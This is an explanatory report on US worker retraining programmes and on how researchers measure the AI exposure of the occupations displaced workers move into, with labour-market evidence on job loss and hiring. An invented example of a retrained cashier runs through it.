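# Retraining displaced workers and the AI exposure of their next occupations

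## What would it mean to retrain someone for a job AI automates next?

Worker retraining means teaching new job skills to adults who have lost a job, expect to lose one or cannot find one. Governments have paid for it for decades to help workers who lose jobs because of trade, plant closures and new technology. In the United States, where most of the evidence comes from, the first large federal scheme was the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962. It enrolled 1.9 million people between 1963 and 1972, and one of its stated aims was to help workers cope with automation. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived both the advice to retrain and the objection that the new job may be as easy to automate as the old one. Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, wrote that very often "workers appear to retrain from one automation-susceptible occupation to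 another", but gave no figures.

Take an invented case. A supermarket in Ohio closes, and one of its cashiers, aged 41, loses her job. A caseworker at the public job centre approves a voucher for a five-month course in office administration, and afterwards she finds work answering customers' questions for an insurance company. Cashiers and customer service representatives both feature prominently in the most AI-exposed fifth of the training records that Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, so by that measure she has gone from one highly exposed occupation to another. (Her case is possible rather than typical. Customer service representatives in the same records often went on to physical work such as truck driving or moving.)

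Has retraining failed her? To say so of her, and of displaced workers generally, one would have to show four things:

1. Displaced workers enter exposed occupations.
2. Training sends them there, and not only the job market.
3. Exposure leads to job loss in those occupations.
4. The loss comes soon enough to spoil the investment.

Finding out where displaced workers go takes different evidence from finding out whether training sent them there. Researchers can count moves between occupations using surveys that ask people about their lost and current jobs, or official records that give an occupation before and after. These counts don't show whether a course caused the move, since the cashier might well have taken the same insurance job without it. To measure the course's effect, researchers need to compare trainees with similar people who did not train. Hyman and colleagues therefore matched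 each trainee with a comparable jobseeker who received only job-search help. Jacobs stresses a known weakness of matching, which is that people who sign up for training may differ in ways that no dataset captures, such as initiative.

Many trainees also end up outside the field they trained for. The Department of Labor's *Statewide Performance Report WIOA Adult PY 2024* puts training-related employment at 37.4% in the main federal programme for adults and 37.6% in the one for laid-off workers. Missing records may partly explain these low figures, but the subject of a course is at best a rough guide to the job that follows.

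Employment data over time can show whether exposed occupations lose jobs, but early results conflict. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* contrasts two studies from 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, using payroll records, found that employment fell more for young workers in highly exposed occupations, with little difference by exposure among older workers. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, using a smaller household survey, found that unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations. Neither result is much help in predicting how exposure would affect a 41-year-old who is new to her occupation.

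The value of retraining depends partly on how long the new job lasts. The 1962 programme typically trained women for clerical and administrative work. Office clerks are now among the workers most exposed to AI, but someone who trained as one in 1965 could have worked until retirement before chatbots reached offices, so today's exposure hardly makes the courses a mistake. Likewise, the cashier's five months of classes may be well worth it if the insurance job lasts eight years, but may not be if it lasts only one.

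### Displacement, retraining and occupation codes

A displaced worker is someone who lost a job because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. Technology need not be the cause. Karen Ni, one of Hyman's co-authors, says in the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* that the job losses in their data could have any cause, such as the closure of a regional office. The cashier counts as displaced whether self-checkout machines or a rent increase closed the shop. American law uses the term "dislocated worker" for people who have lost a job through a layoff or closure or have received notice. For many of them, it also requires that they be unlikely to return to their previous industry or occupation.

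Retraining covers classroom courses, on-the-job training and apprenticeships. It does not include help with a CV or with finding vacancies, although the office that offers retraining usually offers this help too. Programs range from nursing degrees to courses in data analysis with Microsoft Office and Python, both of which Hyman and colleagues give as popular examples. According to Jacobs, the top destinations nationally are health care and transportation. A smaller group goes into office administration, the field the cashier chose.

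Researchers follow these moves through occupation codes. The US Standard Occupational Classification gives each occupation a six-digit number, such as 41-2011 for cashiers and 43-4051 for customer service representatives. The first two digits mark a broad group, with 41 for sales and 43 for office work. When a worker's code changes, researchers record a move from an origin occupation to a destination occupation and look up an exposure score for each.

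The method is imprecise because an employee who untangles disputed insurance claims and one who reads out opening hours may share an occupation code, and therefore an AI exposure score. Codes are also missing for most trainees, because local boards decide whether to report them. Hyman and colleagues had complete codes for only 22% of training spells. They found mostly negligible differences between the people with codes and the rest, which is somewhat reassuring.

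### Exposure and automation

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Automation happens when an employer uses a machine to do that work. Hyman and colleagues treat exposure as potential rather than realised substitution, and Jacobs notes that employers may be unable or unwilling to automate what a machine could do. Automation also doesn't always lead to job loss, since an employer can automate some tasks and keep everyone on.

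Exposure can even be good for the worker. One common measure rates each task by whether a language model could cut the time needed by at least half. Suppose a model halves the time for tasks that fill half of the former cashier's new working day, so that each customer enquiry takes three-quarters as long. Her exposure score is the same however many enquiries come in, but the number of staff hours the insurer needs is not. If the number of enquiries stays the same, the insurer needs a quarter fewer hours. If faster, cheaper service brings in a third more enquiries, it needs as many hours as before (4/3 × 3/4 = 1), and each employee handles a third more enquiries.

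There is some evidence that AI can help workers in this occupation. Hyman and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors in which chatbots helped less experienced customer service workers catch up with their experienced colleagues. A newly retrained worker is almost always inexperienced, so that kind of help would suit her for as long as the insurer still wants a person answering calls.

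Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, rejected AI exposure as a yardstick partly because, they argue, a high score in many cases seems to go with AI that complements workers and raises their wages. They instead used routine task intensity, which measures how far an occupation consists of rule-following tasks and better suits the computerisation of earlier years. They acknowledge that this measure counts a worker's move into less routine work as a success even if it raises her exposure to AI.

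An exposure score also doesn't measure how much losing a job would harm a worker. Two workers in equally exposed occupations may have very different chances of recovering, so Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* combines exposure with research on how people adjust after losing work.

### How the main US training law works

The cashier's voucher would come from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA), the main US law funding job-search help and training. It replaced a 1998 law that had introduced training vouchers. Bloomberg Law's *GOP Workforce Training Bill Advances Through House Committee* (April 2026) reported that a bill to amend the act had cleared committee on a 19–14 party-line vote. Among other changes, the bill would move some adult-learning programmes from the Department of Education to the Department of Labor.

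Two parts of WIOA matter most here. Title I pays for job-search help and training through separate programmes for adults, dislocated workers and young people. The Adult programme is open to anyone aged 18 or over but gives priority to people on low incomes, who made up 73% of its participants in the latest year. Title III funds the Wagner-Peyser Employment Service, which helps people look for work but does not train them. The participant counts below come from the Department of Labor's performance report, and the funding figures from its notice of allotments, *Program Year (PY) 2026 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) Title I* (2026).

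| Programme | Participants, July 2024–June 2025 | Received training | Share trained | Appropriation, programme year 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 250,160 | 109,506 | 44% | $876 million |
| Dislocated Worker | 187,108 | 37,119 | 20% | $1,396 million |
| Youth | 121,531 | 34,956 | 29% | $948 million |
| Wagner-Peyser | 2,561,317 | n/a | n/a | $675 million |

The rows overlap because about 85% of dislocated workers enrol in more than one programme. The Department of Labor's *PY 2024 Annual Narrative* gives a combined total of just over 2.7 million participants, excluding people who only used self-service tools or picked up information. The roughly 182,000 trainees are less than 7% of that total. Jacobs and Canedy put the share at about 5% over a longer period. Their figure looks far lower than the shares in the table because they also count the millions who came only for help with a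 job search.

The four appropriations add up to about $3.9 billion, but much of that never reaches a classroom. In 2024–25 the Adult programme spent $435 million on career services, such as job-search help and skills assessment, and $270 million on training, or $2,469 per trainee. (The same dollar totals appear under every other programme in the Department of Labor's report, apparently by mistake, so its figure of $7,285 per dislocated trainee is best ignored.)

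States vary widely around the national averages. For the previous year, the Congressional Research Service's *State Service Data for the Adult Activities Program* (2025) shows spending per adult trainee of $208 in Florida and $8,878 in Kansas. South Dakota trained 12% of its adult participants, while Delaware trained 91%.

These sums are small by the standards of American education. Jacobs and Canedy, drawing on work by the economist David Deming, put spending on WIOA vouchers at around $500 million a year, compared with $25 billion for Pell Grants, the federal grants for low-income students. The cashier's bigger cost may be lost wages, because trainees in the Dislocated Worker programme generally study full time.

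A caseworker, whom the federal rules call a career planner, controls the first step in getting a voucher. Under those rules, *Adult and Dislocated Worker Activities Under Title I* (eCFR, 2016), the job centre must conclude after an interview or assessment that job-search help alone is unlikely to get the cashier a job that supports her or pays as well as her old one. It must also find that she needs training to get such a job and has the skills to complete a course. The course must link directly to job openings in the area or somewhere she would commute or move to. WIOA pays only if other grants, including Pell, are unavailable or fall short.

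A caseworker at the centre decides whether she can train, but once approved, she largely chooses the provider herself. She must consult the career planner, but the centre then has to refer her to the provider she selects and set up the voucher, formally an Individual Training Account, unless the year's training money has run out. States and local boards may cap the voucher's value and duration. Her choice of provider complicates any claim that training "sends" workers into exposed jobs, although the state and local employers' demand have already limited her options.

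The state limits participants to a list of approved providers and programmes. Registered apprenticeships qualify automatically. For all other programmes, the governor sets the criteria. New programmes are approved for one year, and renewal depends partly on results and on how closely the course relates to occupations in demand. States must publish cost and performance information with the list, but Jacobs and Canedy, again citing Deming, report that participants face more than 75,000 programmes without comparable performance data.

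Providers must report, among other results, the share of trainees in work in the second and fourth quarters after they leave, their median earnings in the second quarter, and the share who gain a credential. Governors may add other measures, but none of the required ones tracks a trainee's employment or earnings for much more than a year. A course could therefore score well on all the required measures even if every graduate found an office job and lost it to AI three years later.

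## How do researchers measure an occupation's exposure to AI?

Nearly all exposure scores for American occupations start from O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists what people do in each job. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, used an edition with 19,265 tasks spread over 1,016 occupations. To get from such a list to a score, researchers rate each task for how well a machine could do it or speed it up. They then give each task a weight, scale the weights so that they add up to one, and take the weighted average:

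occupation score = sum over all tasks of (task weight × task rating)

Researchers cannot observe an occupation's exposure to AI directly, so they have tried deriving ratings from crowd workers, patents, language models and chat logs.

### Routine task intensity

The older yardstick predates chatbots by two decades. Economists studying computerisation reasoned that a conventional program can only follow explicit rules, so computers would take over tasks that someone could write down as rules. In the version that the economists David Autor and David Dorn used in 2013, routine task intensity is

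RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

where each term is a rating of how much the job requires that kind of work. "Manual" here means physical work that is hard to reduce to rules, such as driving through traffic, and "abstract" means reasoning and managing. With invented ratings, a bookkeeping clerk with 8 for routine, 2 for manual and 2 for abstract work scores ln 8 − ln 2 − ln 2 = 0.69. A manager with 2, 1 and 8 scores −1.39.

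Unlike conventional programs, AI models learn implicit rules from examples. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) argue that this lets them do mental work that used to count as non-routine. Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with older measures and found that, holding the others constant, exposure to language models rose with routine mental work and fell with routine manual work. A bookkeeper and an assembly-line worker can therefore have similar routine scores but very different AI exposure. A worker who leaves the assembly line for an office may even score lower on routine work and higher on AI exposure, a problem Jacobs and Canedy acknowledged when they chose the routine measure.

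### Three measures from before ChatGPT

Suitability for Machine Learning (2018) is one of the main early AI measures that Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock asked crowd-sourced raters how far software that learns from data could do each task, then combined the ratings using O\*NET's figures for how important each task is to the job. The resulting scores are close together. The middle half of the 750 occupations that Eloundou and colleagues tabulated score between 2.84 and 3.12 on a five-point scale, so a small change in the ratings can move an occupation far up or down the ranking.

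Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans rated abilities instead of tasks. They asked crowd workers how closely each of several AI applications, such as image recognition and language modelling, relates to human abilities listed in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness. An occupation's AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE) is high if it depends on abilities where AI has made progress. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries rank near the top.

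Michael Webb measured exposure using patents rather than people's opinions. He took verb-noun pairs such as "diagnose, disease" from the titles of AI patents and counted how often similar pairs appear in each occupation's task descriptions. The method is transparent and relies on technology that someone has invented. But matching word pairs ignores context, and the method ranks astronomers and water treatment plant operators among the most exposed workers in the country.

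Across these three measures and that of Eloundou and colleagues, no occupation is in the top five for exposure on more than one. The measures also differ on whether higher-paid workers are more exposed. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' comparison, the correlation between exposure and wages is −0.07 for Suitability for Machine Learning, 0.27 for Webb's patent measure and 0.54 for Felten's.

### Alpha, beta and gamma

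Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work, and they gave each task one of three labels.

- **E0:** the model would not save that much time, or the quality would drop.
- **E1:** the model could do it alone, through an ordinary chat window.
- **E2:** the model could not do it alone, but software built on top of it could.

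They then computed three scores. Alpha is the weighted share of E1 tasks. Beta is E1 + 0.5 × E2, which gives half credit to tasks that still need new software. Gamma, called zeta in the 2023 working paper, is E1 + E2. Tasks classed as "core" in O\*NET get twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. Both people and GPT-4 labelled the tasks, and they agreed on the three-way choice about two-thirds of the time.

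Take the job that the former cashier found, answering customers' questions for an insurer. The tasks, labels and times below are invented.

| Task | Weight | Label | Beta rating | Weight × rating | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write replies to customers' emails | 2 | E1 | 1 | 2 | 15% |
| Look up a policy and explain it by phone | 2 | E2 | 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| Record each enquiry in the customer's file | 2 | E2 | 0.5 | 1 | 15% |
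| Calm upset callers and settle disputes | 2 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 35% |
| Summarise complaints for the manager | 1 | E1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Open and sort paper post | 1 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| **Total** | **10** | | | **5** | **100%** |

Beta is 5/10 = 0.50. Alpha counts only the two E1 tasks, so it is 3/10 = 0.30. Gamma also gives full credit to the E2 tasks, so it is 7/10 = 0.70. Weighting the tasks by working time instead of by the core/supplemental rule lowers beta to 0.40, because upset callers take up so much of the day.

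Eloundou and colleagues gave E2 tasks half credit to allow for the extra investment that the software would need. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) tested how much that choice affects the number of American workers in occupations that score above 0.5, using the 2023 labels throughout. The number is 5.5 million with no credit for E2 tasks, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. They regard the weight as a value judgement about how much unrealised potential should count today, which no data can settle. That seems right for a score meant to describe the present. Someone choosing a course now is probably more concerned with whether the software will exist by the time they have the job, and gamma, which gives E2 tasks full credit, may be the better guide to that.

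### Measures based on use and on training

People may not use AI for a task even when it could speed the task up. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, therefore built observed exposure from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Under the formula, as Mouchel and colleagues set it out, a task scores above zero only if it has at least 100 work-related uses in the sample and a beta rating of at least 0.5 in the 2023 data. Its score then ranges from 0.5 to 1, and is higher the more people hand the task over completely instead of working on it with the model. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the scores across tasks, weighting them by Claude's estimates of how much time each task takes.

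Suppose people often use Claude to write customer emails (scored 0.8) and summarise complaints (0.5), and the other tasks fall below the threshold. With the time shares in the table, the job's observed exposure is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.15, compared with a time-weighted beta of 0.40. Such low scores are normal, since only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched had any recorded exposure. Some of the zeros are tasks people don't use AI for, but others are tasks they do with another company's product or an insurer's own system, neither of which Anthropic can see.

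Beta and observed exposure are both tied to existing models. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) instead asked which tasks developers could train a model to do through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises a task and gets a reward for doing it well. They used language models to rate each task. The models first check whether the task needs a physical body, and the 43.9% of tasks that do score zero. They rate every other task from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how easily someone can check the result, how cheaply developers can simulate the setting, and how quickly feedback arrives. If the average rating is S, the task's score is (S − 1)/9 × 100, so an average of 7 gives about 67.

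Data entry keyers score highest on this RL Feasibility Index, at 76, and insurance claims and policy processing clerks are in the top ten at 70, so moving from one job to the other within an insurance office would barely reduce a worker's exposure. Some jobs score high on the index but low on beta. Power plant operators and railway conductors write little, so they have low language-model exposure, but they monitor systems in which success is easy to verify. Chief executives and musicians score high on beta but low on the index. The index leaves out robots, so a zero means only that software alone could not learn the work.

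### How far the measures agree

Measures of exposure appear to agree fairly well. Across 756 occupations, Mouchel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the 2023 beta scores and observed exposure. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, found a correlation of 0.83 between beta and Felten's AIOE. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found one of 0.91 between beta and their own index.

Yu points out that beta and AIOE both draw on O\*NET, so they are not independent measures. Observed exposure is even less independent of beta, because a task that GPT-4 labelled E0 in 2023 scores zero however much people use Claude for it. Mouchel and colleagues tested what beta adds beyond that filter by looking only at tasks that had passed it. Given one such task with recorded Claude use and one without, beta ranks the used task higher about 54% of the time (counting ties as half), which is hardly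 better than chance.

Older measures agree less well. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports a correlation of just 0.31 between Webb's patent measure and Felten's, and finds that scores from before language models are hardly related to later ones. Morgan Frank and co-authors compared a decade of measures and found that some pairs were negatively correlated, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026). Felten's measure seems to be an exception in that it is related to newer scores, though not on every test. Eloundou and colleagues found almost no relationship between its 2018 edition and their own scores, but they held several other measures constant, which removes whatever the measures have in common. Yu used the 2021 edition and a plain correlation.

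Two exposure scores with a correlation of 0.83 can still differ substantially for individual occupations. Retraining studies usually split occupations at a cut-off, such as the median or the most exposed fifth, rather than using the whole scale, so a small difference in score can move an occupation near the cut-off to the other side. If two scores follow a joint bell curve (a bivariate normal distribution) with correlation r, the share of occupations above one median and below the other is arccos(r)/π. The table shows this share for the three correlations, along with the equivalent for the top fifth.

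| Beta compared with | Correlation | On opposite sides of the medians | In beta's top fifth but not the other measure's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure | 0.64 | 28% | 48% |
| Felten's AIOE | 0.83 | 19% | 32% |
| RL Feasibility Index | 0.91 | 13% | 23% |

With a correlation of 0.64, the two measures can disagree about nearly half of the "most exposed" occupations. These figures are rough because real scores don't follow a bell curve. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that 8.7% of the positions they studied, or 8.2 million jobs, were in occupations that scored above the median on either beta or their index and below the median on the other.

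The bigger problem is that physical occupations push the correlation up. Dishwashers and stonemasons, for example, score low on almost any measure of what software can do, and the data include many such occupations. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink dropped the physical tasks, the correlation between their index and beta fell from 0.91 to 0.38. The correlation with gamma fell to about zero, and with the beta scores from human raters it was slightly negative. The measures are good for distinguishing a roofer from an accountant but much worse for distinguishing one desk job from another, which is what the cashier needed when she was choosing between office courses.

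Such disagreement can also make retraining look better than it is. Suppose a researcher studies workers who left the most exposed fifth of occupations. Some of those occupations are in the top fifth only because their scores are too high. If the workers move to jobs that are actually just as exposed, the new jobs' scores will be lower on average, because those jobs weren't selected for high scores. The researcher would see a fall in exposure that never happened. Scoring the moves again with a second measure is a partial check, although two measures built on the same task list may share some errors.

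### What happens as the scores get older

Eloundou and colleagues wrote their labelling rules for a model that could handle text and code, with images counted only as an add-on. They warned that their results might change as models improved. Lund and colleagues found that researchers and policy analysts still use the 2023 scores, often without repeating the warning.

Updating the scores raised some and lowered others. For *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models label the tasks again, assuming a chatbot that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. In the main version, they also gave the models recent news, research and information about working conditions. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had already argued in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that scores should rest on evidence and not only on what a language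 model assumes about a task. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. AI did not get worse at transcribing speech between 2023 and 2026, so the fall must come from a change in method, probably from giving more weight to the demands of working live in a courtroom. The difference between an old score and a new one can therefore reflect both progress in AI and changes in how researchers measure exposure.

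Exposure scores also depend heavily on which model rates the tasks. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 to apply the 2023 rules to the same tasks. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model, and pairs of models gave the same label as little as 57% of the time. For example, the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%. The three newer models are roughly the same age, so age cannot explain the gap between them. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Yin and her co-authors call the approach circular because it uses AI to measure exposure to AI. They recommend reporting results from several models.

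Changing the model that does the scoring sometimes affects occupations' rankings less than their scores. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rescored their index with two other models and got correlations of 0.97 with the original, although one of the models gave noticeably higher scores overall. Schaal, using different questions, found correlations between models of 0.60 to 0.81. If a new model raises every score by a similar amount, the most exposed fifth of occupations stays much the same, but the number above a fixed line such as 0.5 can rise sharply.

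All this affects studies that apply a single set of scores to job moves made over ten years or more. Keeping the scores fixed ensures that any change in the average exposure of workers' new jobs comes from where the workers went, not from revisions to the scores. But a 2023 score attached to a 2014 move describes a risk that neither the worker nor the caseworker could have known about, from a technology that did not yet exist. Using that score also assumes that the job consisted of the same tasks in 2014. O\*NET has changed since 2023 too, and Lund and colleagues count twelve quarterly updates that added, dropped or re-rated tasks.

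Uneven progress can turn a move to lower exposure into a move to higher exposure. Suppose someone leaves an occupation with a beta of 0.55, whose tasks are all E0 or E1, for the insurance job at 0.50. On the 2023 scores, the move lowers exposure by 0.05. Now suppose that chatbots learn to look up policies and update customer files without any special software. Those two tasks change from E2 to E1, and the insurance job's beta rises to 0.70. The old occupation has no E2 tasks, so its beta stays at 0.55, and the same move now raises exposure by 0.15. Calculating alpha and gamma alongside beta would have given some warning, because the insurance job's gamma was already 0.70.

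## Do exposure scores predict which occupations shrink?

An occupation's exposure score should worry a trainee only if it helps predict lost jobs, fewer openings or lower pay. American studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that workers in exposed occupations have not lost their jobs much more often than other workers. But employers seem to be hiring fewer young people into those occupations, though how much of that is due to AI is still in dispute.

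### Job losses

Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, tested five exposure measures for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. For their main results, they split workers into fifths using Felten's AIOE. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. The most exposed workers were also the least likely to leave the labour force, so their unemployment figures probably don't leave out many people who gave up looking for work.

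The answer depended somewhat on the measure. On two of the five, both based on ratings by language models, unemployment rose slightly more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else (by about 0.2 points on beta and 0.3 on the other). Exposed workers are better educated and better paid than average, and such workers usually have lower unemployment. If a slowdown mainly hurt less exposed workers, such as construction helpers, the figures could look like this even if AI had put some accountants out of work.

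Job losses may also fall on someone other than the exposed worker. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one high-skilled worker, who has a high exposure score, and two low-skilled ones. AI starts doing a third of the high-skilled worker's tasks, and she uses the time to do some of her colleagues' work. The firm then keeps her and lays off one of them.

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, got a more worrying result from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They asked language models how much of each occupation's work AI could do at five stages of its development, from early machine learning to agents. Between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25, occupations whose exposure rose more tended to have falling employment, rising unemployment and shorter hours. The associations were stronger for workers under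 30 and over 50. The exposure of customer service representatives, the occupation the former cashier entered, rose from about 50% with early chatbots to over 80% with reasoning models. However, the survey is not designed to represent individual occupations, so changes at that level are noisy.

Exposure may matter more where employers use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026), a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, combines beta scores with a measure of adoption, the share of an industry's job adverts that ask for AI skills. Workers who are high on both measures have lower unemployment than those who are low on both, mainly because they lose jobs less often. But their unemployment rate has risen more than other groups' since language models arrived. Those out of work became less likely to find a job, while rates of job loss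 changed by similar amounts across the groups.

Ahn and Carollo estimate that language models have raised the natural rate of unemployment, roughly the rate when the economy is neither booming nor in recession, by about 0.2 percentage points. That is about 340,000 people in a labour force of about 170 million. Ahn and Carollo stress that the estimate is very uncertain.

Some evidence also points to layoffs. Ahn and Carollo found that high-exposure, high-adoption workers made up a growing share of permanent job losers aged 25 to 64, especially among graduates. A 2026 study by Hyman and others, which Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

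### Hiring

The clearest evidence of a hiring slowdown comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which updates a 2025 study of payroll data from the company ADP. It follows 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026, all at firms that were in the data throughout. From November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (1 − 0.89/1.10). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

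As in 2025, older workers show no such gap. The table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, first unadjusted and then adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation who went to college.

| Age | Difference in growth, no adjustment (percentage points) | Allowing for college share |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
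| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the −17.9 estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. Controlling for education halves it, which could mean something other than AI is hurting young graduates. But AI may affect graduates' work most, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

Employers reduced young workers' employment mainly by hiring fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left jobs fell in both groups of occupations, and by at least as much in the most exposed. The decline in employment was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Base pay hardly responded. However, Ahn and Carollo found that exposed workers' wages had been growing faster than others' before language models arrived, and that this advantage has since shrunk.

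In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) looked for the same pattern in public data through September 2026. In the Current Population Survey, employment in exposed occupations relative to other occupations fell about 12% more for young people than for older workers. But the number of young people in exposed work barely changed, and the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 2% when they gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month.

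Their historical comparison casts more doubt on AI as the cause. Using employers' records, they found that younger workers' employment in exposed occupations had fallen by about 16% in relative terms by the end of 2025. The same calculation gives declines of about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for the 2008–09 recession, both of which predate today's chatbots. In those downturns, however, exposed employment also fell for older workers, whereas recently it seems to have held up.

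Meng and Chen also show that the split between hiring and departures depends on how each is defined. Someone who starts a job in January and leaves before the end of March counts as both a hire and a departure in one set of figures, and as neither in another. The net change in employment is the same either way.

Other evidence also points to an effect on hiring. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers with high observed exposure, but they did find a 14% relative decline in young people's entry into exposed occupations, which was barely statistically significant. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring. It puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026.

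*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026), a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, extends the argument to all white-collar work. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the report finds about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million expected from the 2005 to 2019 trend. Its researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment could fall that much without layoffs if employers don't replace people who leave.

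The 1.5 million is the gap between actual employment and an extended trend line, so it cannot show what caused the shortfall. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Job adverts offer somewhat better evidence that AI played a part. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of adverts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but almost unchanged across the economy.

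The labour market as a whole has been steadier. Gould (2026) reports in *Economic Indicators JOLTS analysis* that hiring rose slightly and layoffs fell slightly in September 2026, while new entrants were still struggling.

### Why fewer openings hurt newly retrained workers

Suppose an insurer employs 100 customer service representatives and normally replaces the 20 who leave each year. This year it hires only 15, so the team shrinks by 5% without layoffs, but the number of openings falls by 25%. The former cashier needs one of those openings when her course ends, so the drop affects her more than the existing staff, who only need to keep their jobs.

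Employers can also fill changed roles with current employees. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey cited by Ahn and Carollo found that firms were more likely to retrain workers in exposed occupations than to lay them off. This helps current employees but may leave fewer openings for people who retrained elsewhere.

A short course may also teach what AI does best. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment declined among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. They also found that experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on know-how gained through practice. After five months in a classroom, the cashier has mostly textbook knowledge of her new occupation, although her years of dealing with shoppers should help with upset callers.

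These studies can't show whether a career changer like the cashier has the same trouble as a young graduate, because they sort people by age and most workers in their forties are established in their occupations. Suppose career changers normally add 3% a year to the 41–49 group in exposed occupations, and employers cut that hiring by a fifth. After three and a half years the group would be about 2% smaller than it would otherwise have been. That is well within the margin of error of the payroll estimate for that age group (roughly −3 to +9 points), so a serious problem for retrained workers could go unnoticed.

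### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known forecast of this kind is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. Machine learning researchers judged whether 70 occupations could be automated, and Frey and Osborne used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702. They concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

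Twelve years later, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues wrote that the widespread employment effects people feared in the 2010s had not materialised. This does not quite refute Frey and Osborne, who estimated what machines would be able to do and did not predict how many jobs would be lost. But because their forecast gave no firm date or number of lost jobs, it is hard to prove wrong and of little use to someone choosing a retraining course.

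The ranking of occupations has aged badly as a guide to AI exposure. Frey and Osborne gave cashiers a 97% probability of automation, customer service representatives 55% and developers of software applications 4%. A caseworker with that list would have thought the cashier's move to the insurance company a clear improvement, and a move into software better still. Ahn and Carollo's grouping by beta reverses the order: cashiers are in the lowest of four bands, customer service representatives in the third and software developers in the highest. (Beta ignores self-checkout machines, so cashiers are not necessarily safe.)

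### Learning to code

Advice to displaced workers in the 2010s was consistent with the 2013 list. The Obama administration's TechHire programme, launched in 2015, promoted coding boot camps as a quick way into well-paid work. In 2019 Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, suggested that coal miners could learn to program.

Since then AI has become good at much of what a boot camp teaches. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a rise in AI scores on software engineering benchmarks from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. AI agents now often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Meng and Chen disclose that such agents wrote analysis code for their study of young workers.

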